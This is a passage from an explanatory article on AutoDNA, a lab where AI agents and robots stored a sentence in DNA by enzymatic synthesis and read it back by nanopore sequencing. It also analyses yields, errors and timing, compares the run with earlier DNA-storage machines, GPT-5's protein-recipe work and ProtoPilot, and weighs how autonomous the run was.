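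The Shanghai team could reply that AutoDNA already solves part of this problem. Wu and colleagues write that their design removes the need for people to model the instruments or write control code by hand. A laboratory with a different thermal cycler would then only have to give the program developer a different manual. According to VnExpress, Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer in Raleigh, North Carolina, finds AutoDNA remarkable for how much it automates and how easily it brings different kinds of equipment together.

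A language model also handles small differences between interfaces better than ordinary software does. The pipette function that 网易科技 calls "transfer" is named "move" in the preprint's code. An ordinary program written for one name would fail if given the other, but a language model can infer from the description that they do the same thing.

But even with a manual, someone has to place each machine within reach of the robotic arm and measure exactly where the arm should set down a tube. Turner notes that people built and configured the laboratory, and anyone who wanted a second AutoDNA would have to repeat that work with their own equipment. Some instruments may not accept commands from outside software. The team has reported results only from its own platform, so nobody knows how much of the system would work in another laboratory.

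A standard would reduce the repeated work, because laboratories could test an instrument's control code once and then share it. For now, research groups are designing their own systems. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan, also argues that AI agents need to control real laboratories. It proposes a "declarative stack", which generally means layers of software that take a description of the desired result and work out the steps. Unless such projects agree on a common interface, an instrument maker that wanted to support AI agents would have to support each project's system separately.

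## Making the strands and reading them back

After the planner designed the sequences and the program developer wrote the code, AutoDNA built 78 strands of DNA. The enzyme it used adds one base at a time, so each strand needed eight rounds of the same short procedure.

### Adding a base

The enzyme is terminal deoxynucleotidyl transferase (TdT), which immune cells make, according to Harvard Magazine's *Using DNA for data storage*. TdT attaches whatever bases are available to the end of a strand, whereas most enzymes that build DNA copy an existing strand. A chemist can therefore control the sequence by supplying only one kind of base at a time.

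TdT can't start a strand from nothing, so every strand begins with a short starter strand. AutoDNA's starter strands are attached to magnetic beads, tiny particles that a magnet can pull to the side of a tube. TdT also doesn't stop after one base, so if it were given ordinary G, it would add a long run of Gs. The chemists therefore use bases with a small chemical block where the next base would attach. As *Large-Scale de novo Oligonucleotide Synthesis for Whole-Genome Synthesis and Data Storage* explains, the strand then stops growing after a single addition.

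If the next base in a strand is G, the cycle goes like this:

1. The pipette adds TdT and blocked G to the tube, and the enzyme joins one G to the end of each strand.
2. A magnet holds the beads in place, with the strands still attached, while the pipette takes away the used liquid and washes them. Any G left behind could join a strand in the next cycle, where it doesn't belong.
3. A chemical removes the block. Wu and colleagues don't name theirs, but *Biocatalytic Synthesis of Antiviral Nucleosides, Cyclic Dinucleotides, and Oligonucleotide Therapies* describes a system with the same kind of block that uses sodium nitrite.
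4. After another wash, the strand is ready for its next base.

Every strand in a tube gets the same base in each cycle, so strands with different sequences have to grow in separate tubes. AutoDNA could mix them only after the last cycle.

Most commercial DNA comes from an older method, phosphoramidite chemistry, which also adds blocked bases one by one but uses organic solvents and no enzyme. Forget, Krawczyk and colleagues put its success rate at 99.5 percent or more per base in *Evolving a terminal deoxynucleotidyl transferase for commercial enzymatic DNA synthesis* (2025). According to Harvard Magazine, it usually takes about three minutes per base. But it produces hazardous waste, and its harsh chemicals gradually damage the DNA. The yield of complete strands falls off beyond 150 to 200 bases, though *Article Watch*, a digest of recent laboratory methods, describes a 2025 experiment that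 made a gene of 1,728 bases chemically.

*Highly Ordered DNA Framework Interface Enables Efficient Enzymatic Oligonucleotide Synthesis* sets out the benefits that supporters of enzymes expect: longer strands, less damage and much lower costs. Length and damage hardly matter for a strand of eight bases, and the chemical method would have made more of those strands correctly. For AutoDNA, the main practical advantage was probably that TdT works in water, so the robots could use the same pipettes and tubes as in their other experiments. Phosphoramidite chemistry needs dry solvents and usually runs on a dedicated machine.

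### How the agents found the recipe

The agents had worked out AutoDNA's recipe for this cycle in an earlier experiment, in which a user asked for a state-of-the-art yield in as little time as possible and ranked yield above time. The measure was the stepwise yield, the share of growing strands that correctly gain the intended base in one cycle. These are the figures Wu and colleagues give in the preprint:

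| Round | What the agents tried | Stepwise yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lysis buffer for washing the beads | 93.00% |
| 1 | B&W buffer for washing | 93.98% |
| 2 | Tween-20, a mild detergent | 94.20% |
| 3 | More cobalt chloride | 96.23% |
| 4 | More TdT and more blocked bases | 98.01% |
| 5 | Less time for adding each base | 97.79% |

The planner and the literature researcher found the two washing buffers in published work. Lysis buffers are made to break cells open, while B&W ("binding and washing") buffer is commonly used with magnetic beads. When the better buffer still gave a disappointing yield, the planner turned to the hypothesis proposer, whose suggestions led to the next three changes. Cobalt was sensible to try because TdT needs metal ions to work.

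The planner then tried to save time by shortening the reaction. The yield fell, so it stopped.

The two increases in concentration account for 3.8 of the 5 points the agents gained. The yield rose by 0.22 points with the detergent and fell by the same amount with the shorter reaction, which made the planner stop. The preprint gives only one yield per round, with no margin of error, so either change could be chance variation.

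It is also unclear which recipe AutoDNA kept. The user cared most about yield, which favours the fourth round. But 网易科技 describes the final recipe in the Nature version as a balance between yield and time, with an average of 97.8 percent, which matches the fifth round's 97.79 percent to one decimal place.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this kind of open-ended search can turn up options that human experts might overlook. In the published rounds, the agents made reasonable choices and improved the result without a list of settings to work through. But a biochemist with a sluggish enzyme would probably also try a different buffer, a detergent and higher concentrations, so these rounds don't show that the agents found anything an expert would have missed. The extra enzyme and blocked bases also made every cycle more expensive, though the user hadn't asked for a cheap recipe.

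### How close the yield came to the experts'

To check the recipe, the researchers analysed the eight-base test strand with gel electrophoresis. In this method, an electric field pulls DNA through a gel, and shorter strands travel faster, so strands that differ by one base form separate bands. In the preprint version, 83.27 percent of the strands reached full length after eight cycles, which corresponds to an average yield of 97.7 percent per cycle. The average in the Nature version is 97.8 percent.

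Both accounts describe the result as comparable to what human experts had achieved. The preprint's benchmark comes from *Enzymatic DNA Synthesis by Engineering Terminal Deoxynucleotidyl Transferase*, in which Lu and colleagues (2022) reshaped a TdT to accept bases with the same block that AutoDNA uses. They averaged 98.7 percent successful additions. AutoDNA missed or botched about 2.3 percent of additions, nearly twice their 1.3 percent.

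The best enzymes have since done better. Forget and colleagues, at the company Codexis, report over 99 percent in 90-second reactions, after changing the enzyme itself through 32 rounds of laboratory evolution that replaced about a fifth of its building blocks. AutoDNA's agents could only adjust the conditions around an existing enzyme, so the fairer comparison is with Lu's result, which they came close to matching.

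It was also easy to conclude too much from the test strand, because it contained only G and T. Forget and colleagues explain that natural TdTs work better with some bases than others and are sensitive to the last three bases already on the strand. With 64 possible endings and four possible new bases, there are 256 combinations. A strand of alternating Gs and Ts covers at most five of them, and the Hawking strands also needed As and Cs.

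### Why short strands suit the method

Small losses add up because every cycle has to succeed to make a perfect strand. If each cycle succeeds with probability *p*, the share of perfect strands after *n* cycles is *pⁿ*. For AutoDNA, *p* is 0.978 and *n* is 8, so about 84 percent of the strands should be perfect. At the same success rate, only about 1.2 percent of 200-base strands would be perfect (0.978²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.012).

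| Stepwise yield | 8 bases | 16 bases | 100 bases | 200 bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% (AutoDNA, Nature version) | 84% | 70% | 11% | 1% |
| 98.7% (Lu and colleagues) | 90% | 81% | 27% | 7% |
| 99.5% (chemical synthesis) | 96% | 92% | 61% | 37% |

Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Frameworks, System-Level Platforms, and Emerging Trends in DNA Data Storage*, give nearly the same formula but with *n* − 1 cycles. That version suits chemical synthesis, where the first base is normally already on the solid support. AutoDNA's starter strand isn't part of the message, so all eight bases must each be added in a separate cycle. Luo and colleagues also warn that the formula is idealised, since real yields vary with the sequence and between cycles.

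The table helps explain why AutoDNA's strands were so short, even though the index took up half of each one. Strands of 16 bases would have been a reasonable compromise, since the message would have fitted on far fewer of them and about 70 percent would still have been perfect. At 100 bases, however, nearly nine in ten strands would have had a mistake, and decoding would have needed a much stronger error-correcting code.

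### Getting the strands ready for the sequencer

When the researchers asked for the sentence back, the DNA was in one refrigerated tube, as single strands too short to go straight into a nanopore sequencer. *OligoSeq*, a recent nanopore method for short single strands, starts with much longer ones, of 75 to 150 bases, and still has to either copy them many times or give each one a matching second strand before sequencing.

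AutoDNA began with end-tailing, which makes the strands longer and gives them a known sequence at the end. Wu and colleagues don't publish the details, but *New retron systems from environmental bacteria identify triggers of anti-phage defense* describes its use in a different laboratory. There, TdT added about 25 ordinary, unblocked As to each strand in 60 seconds, and the researchers then inactivated the enzyme by heating it to 70 °C for five minutes. Next they added a primer, a short piece of DNA with nine Ts, which pairs with the As. Another enzyme extended the primer along the original strand to make the matching second strand.

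A tail of As causes a problem for any strand whose own last base is A, because that base looks like part of the tail. A decoder can avoid this by counting eight bases from the starter strand instead of looking for the start of the tail. But then a strand that has lost a base can seem complete, because the decoder counts the first A of the tail as the eighth base, and only the check base might reveal the error. Wu and colleagues don't say which base AutoDNA used for its tails or how it handled such cases.

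After end-tailing, each strand probably had the starter sequence on one side of the message and the tail on the other. Primers can attach to both, so the strand can be amplified. The thermal cycler repeatedly heats the DNA to separate the paired strands, then cools it so that primers can attach and an enzyme can copy each strand. Each round can double the amount of DNA, so 20 rounds can turn one molecule into about a million.

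Purification then removed leftover primers, enzymes and salts. This probably involved magnetic beads again, since this half of the run used the magnetic rack. The fluorometer could measure how much DNA was left. In library preparation, AutoDNA would have attached the adapters that a nanopore machine needs. These carry a protein that feeds the DNA through the pore at a controlled speed.

The sequencer's software converted the changes in electric current into bases. To recover the text, a decoder has to find the eight message bases in each read (the sequencer's result for one molecule). The planner could then run its own code in reverse.

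### Missing bases and clumping beads

The researchers used nanopore sequencing on the earlier test strand too, which gave them a breakdown of the errors. In the preprint version, 2.35 percent of bases were missing, 0.25 percent were extra and 0.12 percent were the wrong base. Missing bases made up about 86 percent of all errors. Some of the errors may have come from the sequencer rather than the synthesis.

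A base goes missing if TdT fails to add it, or if the block from the previous cycle is still on the strand. The strand can then gain the next base and finish one base short. Chemical synthesis normally includes a "capping" step, which permanently stops any strand that has missed a base from growing. The cycle in the preprint has no such step, so AutoDNA's faulty strands could keep growing.

If clumping beads are to blame, as Wu and colleagues suspect, the reason may be that strands inside a clump have less contact with the enzyme and the liquid that removes the blocks. The researchers don't report a test of this idea, but their own figures for the eight cycles give it some support:

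| Cycle | Base added | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 94.25% |
| 2 | G | 98.89% |
| 3 | T | 98.66% |
| 4 | G | 98.66% |
| 5 | T | 98.81% |
| 6 | G | 97.37% |
| 7 | T | 95.36% |
| 8 | G | 96.61% |

In cycles 4, 6 and 8, the enzyme had the same task of adding a G to a strand ending in TGT. The share of correct additions fell from 98.66 to 97.37 to 96.61 percent. For adding a T to a strand ending in GTG, it fell from 98.81 percent in cycle 5 to 95.36 percent in cycle 7. The sequence can't explain these declines, so something else seems to have got worse as the synthesis went on. The beads could have been clumping, since the magnet pulls them together in every cycle, but gradual chemical damage to the strands might cause the same decline.

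The poor result in the first cycle needs a different explanation, because the beads had barely been used. In that cycle, the enzyme was adding to the end of the starter strand, and it may work less well with that sequence.

In the storage run, missing bases were again the most common error. The researchers hope to reduce them by dealing with the clumping. A better recipe might not be enough, and the fix could be as simple as using different beads or shaking more vigorously.

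### An exact sentence from imperfect molecules

Even with a mistake in about one strand in six, the text came back without a wrong letter because AutoDNA didn't have to rely on any particular molecule. Each of the 78 designs existed in a huge number of copies. A trillionth of a mole, a small amount in a laboratory, is about 600 billion molecules.

Different copies mostly have mistakes in different places. Suppose the design is ACGTCAGT. One copy may lack the first C, another the second G, and a third may have an extra T, but most copies are still ACGTCAGT, so a decoder can choose the most common version.

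Suppose 84 percent of the reads are correct, and the decoder accepts a sequence only if more than half of the reads for that strand agree on it. With five reads per strand, the right sequence would fail to get a majority for about 3 percent of strands, or two or three of the 78. With 25 reads per strand, the chance of any such failure in the whole message is about 0.3 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the decoder can match every read to the right strand. The second assumption is a little optimistic, because an error in the index can make a read look as if it came from another strand.

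The decoder can avoid much of that trouble by throwing away reads that don't have eight bases or that fail the check. Most of AutoDNA's errors were missing bases, so this would remove most of the faulty reads, except where a tail hides the gap. Losing a fifth of the reads hardly matters when a sequencer can produce many thousands. Wu and colleagues don't report how many reads AutoDNA used or exactly how it combined them.

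Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Organick and colleagues stored a much larger message, over 200 megabytes, in 13 million strands of 150 bases and recovered every file without errors from a median of about five reads per strand. That experiment used a strong error-correcting code, whereas AutoDNA had only one check base per strand and a very short message.

Amplification makes reading easier but doesn't add independent evidence. If a faulty molecule is copied a thousand times, all thousand copies have the same fault. Amplification can also favour some strands over others, so a rare strand may get very few reads while a common one gets far more than necessary. With only 78 designs, AutoDNA could make up for this by sequencing more DNA.

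Repeated reading can't correct an error that every copy shares. If the robot code had put a C in place of a G, nearly all the copies of that strand would have had the C, and the decoder would have accepted it unless the check base exposed the error. The exact match is therefore good evidence that AutoDNA handled its list of 624 bases correctly.

Recovering the sentence is weaker evidence of good chemistry. Even with the first recipe's 93 percent success rate per step, about 56 percent of eight-base strands would have been perfect, and a decoder with enough reads could almost certainly have recovered the sentence. The agents' improvements would matter much more for longer strands.

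### Where the time went

In the Nature version, each character took about 4.4 hours and 247 hardware steps. That is just under 20 minutes for each of the 624 bases and an average of one step every 64 seconds, but the steps vary widely in length. The robotic arm closes a tube in a few seconds, while a single call that starts an incubation or a sequencing run can occupy an instrument for much longer.

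Synthesis probably needed most of the steps, because AutoDNA had to build 78 strands, each with its own series of bases, but could then prepare the mixture for sequencing in a single tube. The published accounts don't give separate times for synthesis and sequencing.

In the recipe experiment, the synthesis programs that the agents merged would have taken 1,434.7 minutes to run one after another. If there were four programs and each built an eight-base strand, one strand took about six hours. At that rate, building 78 strands one at a time would have taken roughly 466 hours, nearly three times as long as the entire preprint run, so AutoDNA must have built many of them in parallel.

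The same programs took 398.7 minutes when merged. At that rate, 20 batches of up to four strands would take 133 hours, leaving about 30 of the preprint version's 162.9 hours for everything else. Ten batches of up to eight strands would take 66 hours if the larger batches were no slower. Wu and colleagues don't give the batch size, so the true figure could be outside this range.

Sequencing could also have taken a large share of the time, since a nanopore machine can run for up to three days, although reading such a short message requires very little data. Repairs may have taken some of the time too. In the Nature version, Turner mentions a few equipment failures that needed human help but doesn't link them to a particular experiment. If synthesis did take most of the time, building more strands at once would shorten the run far more than a faster sequencer would.

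## How the run compares with earlier machines and other AI-run laboratories

At least two machines had written a message into DNA and read it back before AutoDNA, and neither used a language model to plan the work. A machine can therefore do every part of a job without making any decisions about it.

### What "end-to-end" means

A system is end-to-end if it carries out every stage from the user's request to the final result without a person's help. It can be end-to-end even if a person chose the steps in advance. A washing machine, for example, fills, washes, rinses and spins on its own, but an engineer decided that it would follow those steps.

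One can check whether a system is end-to-end by listing its stages and looking for any that need a person. In DNA storage, these tend to fall between the synthesis machine and the sequencer. According to *Electric field–guided random-access DNA data storage*, existing systems still depend heavily on skilled technicians to design primers, prepare the amplification and set up the sequencing. Refilling reagents is upkeep rather than a stage, so a system that needs refills can still be end-to-end.

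The result also depends on where the list begins. AutoDNA's list begins with a request in everyday language, which the planner must break into stages, while the earlier machines started with data and stages that were already laid out.

### The device that stored "HELLO"

*Demonstration of End-to-End Automation of DNA Data Storage* (Takahashi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes a benchtop device that cost about $10,000. The team, from the University of Washington and Microsoft, used it to store the word "HELLO", which is 5 bytes, or 40 bits.

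The whole message fitted on one strand of 99 bases, so it needed no index. The device built the strand in 8.4 hours, at about five minutes per base, using phosphoramidite chemistry, the older chemical method. The strand then spent 12 hours in ammonia, which released it from its support and removed the protective chemical groups. A pump added a ready-made preparation mix and, 30 minutes later, pushed the liquid into a nanopore sequencer. Reading and decoding took six minutes, and the full cycle took about 21 hours.

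The sequencer produced 3,469 reads, but the decoder could extract a message region from only 30 of them, and only one of those decoded to the message. One was enough because the strand also carried a 12-bit "hash", a short fingerprint calculated from the message. Only about one random sequence in 4,096 would match its fingerprint. The code could also locate and correct a single wrong base, which AutoDNA's one check base can't do.

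In a second experiment, the team collected 25,592 reads of a similar strand. Nineteen gave the right message, and none that passed the checks gave a wrong one. Because the researchers loaded the sequencer by hand this time, only the first experiment was end-to-end, although the device made the same number of decisions in both.

The researchers had made all of those decisions in advance. They had set the volume and duration of every chemical step, allowing 50 seconds to remove the block from the strand and 120 seconds to attach the next base. They had also prepared a piece of DNA about 1,000 bases long to attach to the strand, because the sequencer's software tended to miss or discard short strands.

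The device could even respond to one kind of problem, air bubbles, which can ruin a sequencing run. A detector closed a valve as soon as it found gas behind the sample. But the researchers had foreseen the bubbles and chosen the response, and the device could not have worked out what to do about a problem they hadn't foreseen.

### DNA-DISK

Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *DNA-DISK*, put the cycle on a microfluidic chip, which moves tiny droplets instead of pumping liquid through tubes. The team, from Xiamen University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, stored a 228-bit file of sheet music. Writing and reading took 4.4 minutes per bit, or about 17 hours in total.

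Like AutoDNA, DNA-DISK builds its strands with an enzyme, one base at a time. It then seals the DNA in agarose, a gel that sets when cooled and melts when heated. The gel keeps different pieces of data apart and protects them from damage. DNA-DISK reads the strands by pyrosequencing, which detects a flash of light when an enzyme adds a matching base.

The DNA-DISK team says its platform is better automated than its rivals, but the team's summary doesn't list what people did during the run. Luo and colleagues describe the platform as an automated prototype with a simple binary code. Neither description suggests that the platform planned its own procedure.

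| | 2019 device | DNA-DISK | AutoDNA (Nature version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 40 bits | 228 bits | 368 bits |
| Total time | about 21 hours | about 17 hours | about 203.5 hours |
| Time per bit | 32 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Synthesis | chemical | enzymatic | enzymatic |
| Equipment | built for DNA storage | built for DNA storage | general laboratory instruments |

AutoDNA's message was the longest of the three, but AutoDNA was no faster per bit than the device from 2019. Ten runs of that device could store 50 characters in 210 hours, which is almost exactly AutoDNA's pace. Takahashi and colleagues also expected that heating the ammonia step would save 10 to 12 hours per run, which would roughly halve the total. (The preprint version of AutoDNA's run was a little quicker than the Nature version, at 27 minutes per bit.)

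### What AutoDNA adds

The two earlier machines were built to store data in DNA. AutoDNA stored data using general-purpose molecular biology instruments, including thermal cyclers, pipettes and a centrifuge, and the same platform also tested samples for genetic material. Its agents produced the procedures and the robot code, including the synthesis recipe they had developed in an earlier experiment.

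Takahashi and colleagues' device was also somewhat adaptable. They designed it in modules and were already using some of them in other projects, such as searching a database held in DNA. But people had to work out each new use. In AutoDNA, a user can ask for a different experiment in a sentence or two, if the platform has the instruments and reagents for it.

This flexibility probably makes AutoDNA slower. In the 2019 device, valves sent each chemical straight to the growing strand. AutoDNA's robotic arm has to carry tubes from one machine to another, and its pipettes have to dispense and remove liquid at every step. A purpose-built machine will probably remain the better choice for anyone who only wants to store data.

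AutoDNA's design makes more sense for a laboratory that keeps changing its experiments. The most direct measure of its advantage would be how long people take to prepare it for a new kind of experiment, compared with how long they take to build or reprogram a conventional system. Wu and colleagues don't report that figure for DNA storage.

### No record for storage

Organick and colleagues had already stored 35 files totaling 200 megabytes in DNA, over four million times as much data as AutoDNA's sentence. Luo and colleagues still use that experiment as an example of large-scale storage in their review of November 2026.

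Organick's team also packed data more tightly than AutoDNA, storing 1.1 bits per base even counting the extra bases used to copy and number the strands. The DNA Fountain scheme reached 1.57. AutoDNA stored 0.59 bits per base in the preprint version, and by the same count the 32 bases that held "HELLO" and its checks stored 1.25.

Several smaller projects also stored more than AutoDNA:

- *Harvard scientists have turned a silicon chip into a DNA writing machine* describes a chip that built 64 strands side by side with an enzyme. They encoded a text of 169 bytes, nearly four times as long as the Hawking sentence, on fewer strands than AutoDNA's 78.
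- *Cost‐Effective DNA Storage System with DNA Movable Type* reports storing 43.7 kilobytes with an automatic printer. It joins pieces from a stock of 350 ready-made ones, much as a printer once set a page from metal type, so it doesn't have to build every strand base by base.
- Tom's Hardware reports a 156.6-kilobyte file on a DNA "cassette tape", with nearly an hour for each read-write cycle. That hour can hardly include making all the DNA from scratch.

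AutoDNA's chemists have also worked on a much larger scale. In January 2025, Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) announced that a team including Chunhai Fan had stored text, images and video in 35,406 DNA strands, among them the *Mona Lisa* and footage of the moon landing. The AutoDNA team could therefore have chosen a bigger message for a different kind of experiment.

### GPT-5 and the protein recipes

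OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs robotic laboratories, carried out the protein project mentioned earlier. The AI decided what to test but didn't write the robots' procedures. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's model GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein without living cells. The method uses lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, which can still make a protein when given the right DNA and chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from the light.

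GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, with 78 different mixtures on each plate and four copies of every mixture. A program rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out. So many failed that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as the experiment needed. The robots then prepared, incubated and measured the mixtures in the approved designs, and GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next round.

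OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) assigns all of the roughly 36,000 mixtures to six rounds of testing, but Smith and colleagues count only 29,527 in those rounds and the rest elsewhere in the project. The work took six months and averaged about 200 mixtures a day. Scientific American's figure of two months covers only the last three rounds.

The researchers had Ginkgo's staff write every procedure that the robots followed, so that GPT-5 would explore mixtures instead of debugging robot code. Staff also made the lysate, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 wrote in its notebook that identical wells differed greatly, people changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also bought many of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested.

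The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the Stanford benchmark's $698. It's hard to say how much of that reduction GPT-5 achieved by itself. After the second round of improvements, the researchers gave it internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the benchmark. At about the same time, they improved the lysate and changed the DNA. Results then got much better, but any of these changes could have helped.

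Based on the researchers' figures, the saving came roughly equally from a lower cost per litre and a higher yield. The benchmark mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.39 grams of protein per litre. The new mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which works out to about $1,283 per litre.

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90 percent of the benchmark's cost. The standard procedure fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 didn't choose them. It did, however, find mixtures that made more protein with less of the expensive ingredients.

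Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design errors. On one, GPT-5 included so many ingredients that it set the amount of water to a negative number, an OpenAI researcher told Scientific American. Ginkgo's staff ran the plate anyway, with slightly more liquid than planned. On the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, glucose and ribose. The robots could carry out this design, but no protein formed.

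### ProtoPilot

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) presents ProtoPilot, which is closer to AutoDNA because its agents write both the procedures and the robot code. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory developed ProtoPilot with Genoria AI, a subsidiary of the laboratory equipment maker MGI.

For its more complex laboratory experiments, ProtoPilot first asked the user about the DNA sequences, the available reagents and equipment, and how to check the result. Once the plan was confirmed, it wrote detailed instructions and turned them into code. AutoDNA's storage run, by contrast, began with a short request and no reported questions from the agents.

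ProtoPilot's developers also built a benchmark of 294 tasks, based on 98 procedures that they use as a gold standard. Part of it tests whether a system can turn a procedure into code that a particular robot could run safely. For example, the code must not mix up two samples or put a tube where the robot can't reach it.

ProtoPilot's developers report an overall pass rate of 89.5 percent in their paper's summary and 96.6 percent in its detailed results. By comparison, none of the general-purpose language models they tested passed more than 35 percent. Wu and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they removed AutoDNA's instrument descriptions, but they reported it for a single experiment.

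The team also tried 34 tasks on each of four makes of laboratory robot. ProtoPilot passed 85 to 91 percent of them on every make, while a rival system, LabScript-AI, passed 9 to 56 percent. This is some evidence that agents can adapt to different manufacturers' machines, which nobody has yet shown for AutoDNA. Because the same team built both ProtoPilot and the benchmark, an outside test would be more convincing.

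A pass rate of around 90 percent can still be too low for a long experiment. If each of the five operations in AutoDNA's reading half needed its own program, and each program had an 89.5 percent chance of being right the first time, the chance of all five being right would be about 57 percent (0.895⁵). If each program had a 96.6 percent chance, the chance for all five would be 84 percent. The benchmark's tasks differ from AutoDNA's, so this is only an illustration of why a long run needs a way to find and fix mistakes.

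Passing the benchmark also doesn't mean an experiment will work, so the team tested ProtoPilot in the laboratory. It made 15 of 16 planned changes to two genes for light-producing proteins. In a harder test, it assembled four pieces of DNA, each about 700 to 800 bases long, from pools of short strands and put them into bacteria.

The first attempt at growing those bacteria failed. Colonies appeared even on the control plate, which should have stayed empty, and the other plates were too crowded to pick out a single colony. ProtoPilot suggested that the antibiotic in the plates had stopped working and that the plates had received too much liquid. It wrote a new procedure with fresh antibiotic plates and less liquid, and the second attempt worked. Because it changed both at once, the result doesn't show which had caused the problem.

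MGI Tech (2026) advertises ProtoPilot as covering "the entire experimental lifecycle". The developers are more careful in their paper, where they list as a limitation that ProtoPilot starts only after a user has set the objective. AutoDNA's storage run also started after people had chosen the goal.

None of these projects covers everything a scientist does. GPT-5 searched for an unknown recipe within procedures people had written. The agents in AutoDNA and ProtoPilot wrote their own procedures, but people already knew what a correct result would look like in the storage run and in ProtoPilot's laboratory tests.

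| System | Task | Stages covered by AI or machines | Who wrote the procedure | Goal | Reported human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 device | Store "HELLO" in DNA | Encoding to decoding | Researchers | Known result | Designing the process, preparing materials |
| DNA-DISK | Store sheet music in DNA | Synthesis, storage and sequencing | Probably researchers | Known result | Not listed in the team's summary |
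| AutoDNA | Store a sentence in DNA | Planning, robot code and the full write-read cycle | AI agents | Known result | Refilling supplies, clearing waste |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Make a protein more cheaply | Choosing mixtures, running tests, analysing results | Ginkgo staff | Discovery | Preparing and loading reagents, improving the process |
| ProtoPilot | Build and modify DNA, grow bacteria | Planning, robot code, execution, revising failed procedures | AI agents | Known results | Setting the goal, answering questions |

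## How autonomous the run was

People asked for the sentence, built the laboratory and kept it stocked. AI agents planned the work and wrote the code, and robots carried it out. Whether the run was autonomous depends on which of these jobs one considers.

### Who did what

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) divides autonomy into four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work and recovers from problems, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It also counts human work before and after an experiment, because a long unattended run can hide a lot of preparation.

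For the storage run, it helps to divide the work a little more finely.

| Question | Answer for the storage run |
|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The researchers, in two short requests |
| Who chose the method? | The agents, partly by reusing a procedure from an earlier experiment |
| Who wrote the instrument code? | The program developer agent |
| Who handled the samples? | The robotic arm, the pipettes and the other instruments |
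| Who dealt with failures? | Unclear |
| Who judged the result? | The planner decoded the text, and the researchers knew what it should say |
| Who built and stocked the laboratory? | People |

The method and the code are the parts of the work most fairly credited to the agents. But people helped with both beforehand by giving each agent its role and archiving the old synthesis procedure.

Knowing how the agents handled any failures would reveal the most about their autonomy, because a system that can solve problems looks the same as one that follows a script until something goes wrong. The published accounts contain no example of an agent solving an unexpected problem during the storage run. The known examples come from AutoDNA's other experiments, such as when the agents switched to a thermal cycler because the heater was busy.

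Anyone could check the result by comparing the sentence written into DNA with the one read back. The researchers themselves did the harder work of deciding what the match proved about AutoDNA.

### The human help

According to Turner, people built and configured the laboratory and prepared reagents before the run. During the run described in the Nature version, they removed waste and restocked buffer solutions, tubes and other supplies, including the 108 pipette tips that VnExpress mentions.

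The figure of 108 pipette tips looks low, because AutoDNA had to add 624 bases, with several liquids for each, and laboratories change tips often to avoid carrying one liquid into another. Tips usually come in boxes of 96, so if the original figure was 108 boxes, people supplied 10,368 tips, or about 17 per base, which would suit the procedure much better. But the Vietnamese text clearly refers to tips, and neither 网易科技 nor EconoTimes gives a number to check it against.

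How much attention the laboratory needed depends on whether people supplied 108 tips or 108 boxes. A person can add 108 tips in a minute or two. Supplying 108 boxes over 203.5 hours would mean adding one about every two hours, day and night, unless the platform could hold many boxes at once.

Turner also mentions human help that bears more directly on autonomy. People had to step in after a few equipment failures, and they interpreted some of the results. Turner doesn't say which experiments involved this help, and the Nature version covers several, including DNA synthesis, data storage and a test for a cancer mutation.

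The equipment failures could well have happened during the storage run, because the machines had many chances to break down over eight days and more than 11,000 steps. 网易科技 says that human involvement was "mainly" limited to waste and supplies, which would allow for an occasional repair. EconoTimes describes the human role as equipment maintenance and gives restocking as an example. In the preprint, however, Wu and colleagues report no manual intervention except refilling reagents.

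The human interpretation more likely concerns other experiments, because the storage run's output was plain text. A gel, for example, produces bands that somebody has to read. AutoDNA's developers used a gel to check their synthesis recipe, and people probably ran it by hand, because the preprint's diagram of the platform shows no equipment for running gels.

This could affect the storage run indirectly, since the run reused that recipe. Wu and colleagues write that the agents improved the recipe without human intervention, but they don't explain how the agents obtained the yield after each round. If people measured the yield, the agents still chose what to try next but depended on people to find out whether it had worked.

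### Where the run falls on published scales

One of the clearest scales comes from Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*. A self-driving laboratory is one in which an algorithm chooses experiments and machines carry them out. The scale has four degrees, which depend on what people still have to do:

- In a piecewise system, a person carries data from the machines to the algorithm and instructions back again.
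- In a semi-closed-loop system, the two communicate directly, but a person has to take measurements or reset something between experiments.
- A closed-loop system does all of this without people.
- A self-motivated system would also set its own scientific goals. Volk and Abolhasani wrote in 2024 that no platform had managed this.

A laboratory where people change the tubes may still fit the third degree, although a strict reading might seem to exclude it. Volk and Abolhasani include one of their own reactors among their closed-loop examples, even though it needed a freshly made ingredient every two days. They report that it could run for two days unassisted and for up to a month with help.

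*Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* takes a similar view of supplies. It adapts a scale for self-driving cars, with the scientist as the driver and the laboratory as the vehicle, and argues that a laboratory can be autonomous even if its reagents, instruments and protocols come from outside, just as a driverless car is still driverless if someone else fills the tank. A person repairing equipment during a run is a more serious exception to autonomy, so it would be useful to know where in the run AutoDNA's equipment failures happened.

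A bigger problem with calling the storage run closed-loop is that it was a single experiment. The term describes a system that does an experiment, learns from it and chooses the next one. AutoDNA's earlier search for a synthesis recipe fits that description much better, provided that the agents got their measurements without human help.

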